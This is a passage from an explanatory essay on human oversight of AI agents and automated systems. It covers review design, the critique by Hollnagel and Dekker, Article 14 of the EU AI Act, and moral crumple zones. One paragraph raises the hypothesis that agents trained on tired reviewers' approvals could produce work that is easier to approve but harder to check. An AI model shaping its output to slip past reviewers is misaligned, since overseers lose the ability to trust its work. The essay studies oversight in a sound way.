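In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) proposed adapting many of these remedies to AI agents. They point out that someone who uses an agent has to do her own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent repeatedly interrupts her for permission, and she gradually stops reading what she approves. She also gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge.

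Proposals for effective oversight would have developers limit what an agent may do without permission and let software check whatever needs no human judgement. The agent would finish a logical unit of work, then show the user all its changes to review as a whole. At important moments it would ask users to record their own view first, or ask what evidence would change their mind. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also stop rewarding reviewers for volume, and would not let people approve output they benefit from.

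Reviewing finished work suits changes to code, which a programmer can usually undo. An agent should still ask before making payments or deleting files, because these actions are harder to undo. Approving a plan in advance is not enough, because a person who sees only the high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a single command (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers by planting errors and recording how they work. A reviewer who spends less and less time on each review but approves as much as before may have stopped reading. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad could also leave the window open longer.

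If developers train agents on approvals from tired reviewers who approve whatever sounds confident, the agents' work could become easier to approve and harder to check. This is a hypothesis that the paper did not test, but if true, it would weaken a popular way of deciding how much freedom to give an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, but approvals are evidence of reliability only if the reviewer would have noticed a failure.

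Nobody has tested all the remedies together, and the experiment on AI plans suggests that two can do worse than one alone. Mitchell and colleagues answer another objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to keep up. The training experiments suggest that people do adapt, but mainly after failures they notice.

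Another objection is that better-trained agents will not need supervision. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. The objection is still partly right, because an overseer who often overrules a much more accurate agent will make the results worse, as a doctor would with a much better AI. But a more accurate agent still cannot settle what its user ought to want, which was the issue in several of the farm analysts' decisions.

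### Hollnagel and Dekker's criticism

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker argue in *The ironies of human factors* that the standard remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) can make matters worse. They object that these remedies all treat the variability of human behaviour as a defect. In their view, systems work largely because people vary what they do to make up for the difference between the work designers imagined and the work that has to be done.

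Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from heart surgery, where a new patient-monitoring system that was meant to help hospital staff gave them extra work. Staff had to develop an elaborate set-up routine to run before each operation so that the screen would show what they needed. Hollnagel and Dekker also argue that breaking a procedure can be safer than following it, because whoever wrote it could not foresee every situation.

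Some of the accidents support them. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby was a precaution, but it helped cause the loss of the F/A-18. The BEA compared flight 447's crew with 13 others, who apparently skipped the unreliable-airspeed procedure and stayed safe. But flight 447's pilots skipped it too, so departing from a procedure doesn't guarantee safety.

*The ironies of human factors* contains no new data on how often remedies backfire, and several remedies have worked. Experiencing missed alarms made students much less likely to overlook the next one. The redesigned MCAS no longer depends on the crew responding quickly. Hollnagel and Dekker criticise Boeing for leaving pilots untrained for MCAS, so they do not object to training that gives people more ways to respond. Their criticism of remedies applies best to measures that add a step without adding information, such as reminding Skitka's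 students to verify, which did not help them.

One recommendation is to ask workers what gets in their way, including the stupidest thing they have to do to make the system work. This requires few resources. On the Royal Majesty, the answers might have revealed that the officers had taught themselves to work around lost satellite signals and expected an alarm every time the signal was lost.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

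The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The Act exempts military systems and mostly leaves aircraft to aviation certification rules, so it would not have governed Maven or MCAS. An agent that helps an analyst evaluate a farming service would probably not count as high-risk.

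Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

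As far as is appropriate and proportionate, people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which is called automation bias in Article 14.

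Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work. Separate confirmation is sensible, since a second crew member who worked alongside the first made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment.

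None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, lists Article 14 among the provisions affected. The EU adopted the delay in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

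The same amendment weakened a more general duty to teach staff about AI. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support their staff's learning, and need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The least promising of Article 14's requirements is that overseers be aware of automation bias, since explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's study reduced only their commission errors. A warning in the manual alone would probably achieve even less. The requirement that overseers be able to detect malfunctions is more demanding, because it gives providers a reason to adopt better displays and training.

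### The moral crumple zone

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies then do harm, because the presence of an overseer makes a flawed algorithm seem safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposes instead that an agency be required to show that its planned form of oversight works before it can adopt an algorithm.

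Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this shifting of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. For example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone, so there was some basis for the blame. But the job was to watch a machine that seldom needed help, a kind of task Bainbridge thought people could not do for long.

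Defenders of oversight laws can accept most of this evidence and still argue that many overseers fail because they lack things that a law can require. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight. Overseers must know that they may override the system, and their training must include cases in which it was wrong. Overriding it must not damage their careers, even if their employer measures how many cases they get through. When they decide, they need to see the system's confidence level, what its output depends on, and its limits.

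The same work gives an example of oversight that lacked these conditions. A shop in India distributed subsidised food using Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When the system led to someone being refused food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the decision.

Legally requiring employers to support human oversight also changes who is to blame when a decision goes wrong. If a law requires only that a person approve each decision, she is the obvious person to punish. But an employer who must by law give her knowledge, time, authority and a means of intervening is at fault for allowing her only a few seconds per case, even if she approved every decision.

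The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and requires a system that people can interrupt, but it does not mention time, except perhaps as part of the "necessary support". No law can make a person stay alert for hours watching a display on which nothing happens. In such jobs, the deployer would have to change the task or not rely on human oversight.

Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch a system's errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that tests of oversight should measure this, along with how well and how quickly people intervene, instead of checking for an approval button. Regulators who asked for these figures would be applying Green's burden of proof. Where a system's answers are clearly right or wrong, deployers could get the figures by planting errors in its output.
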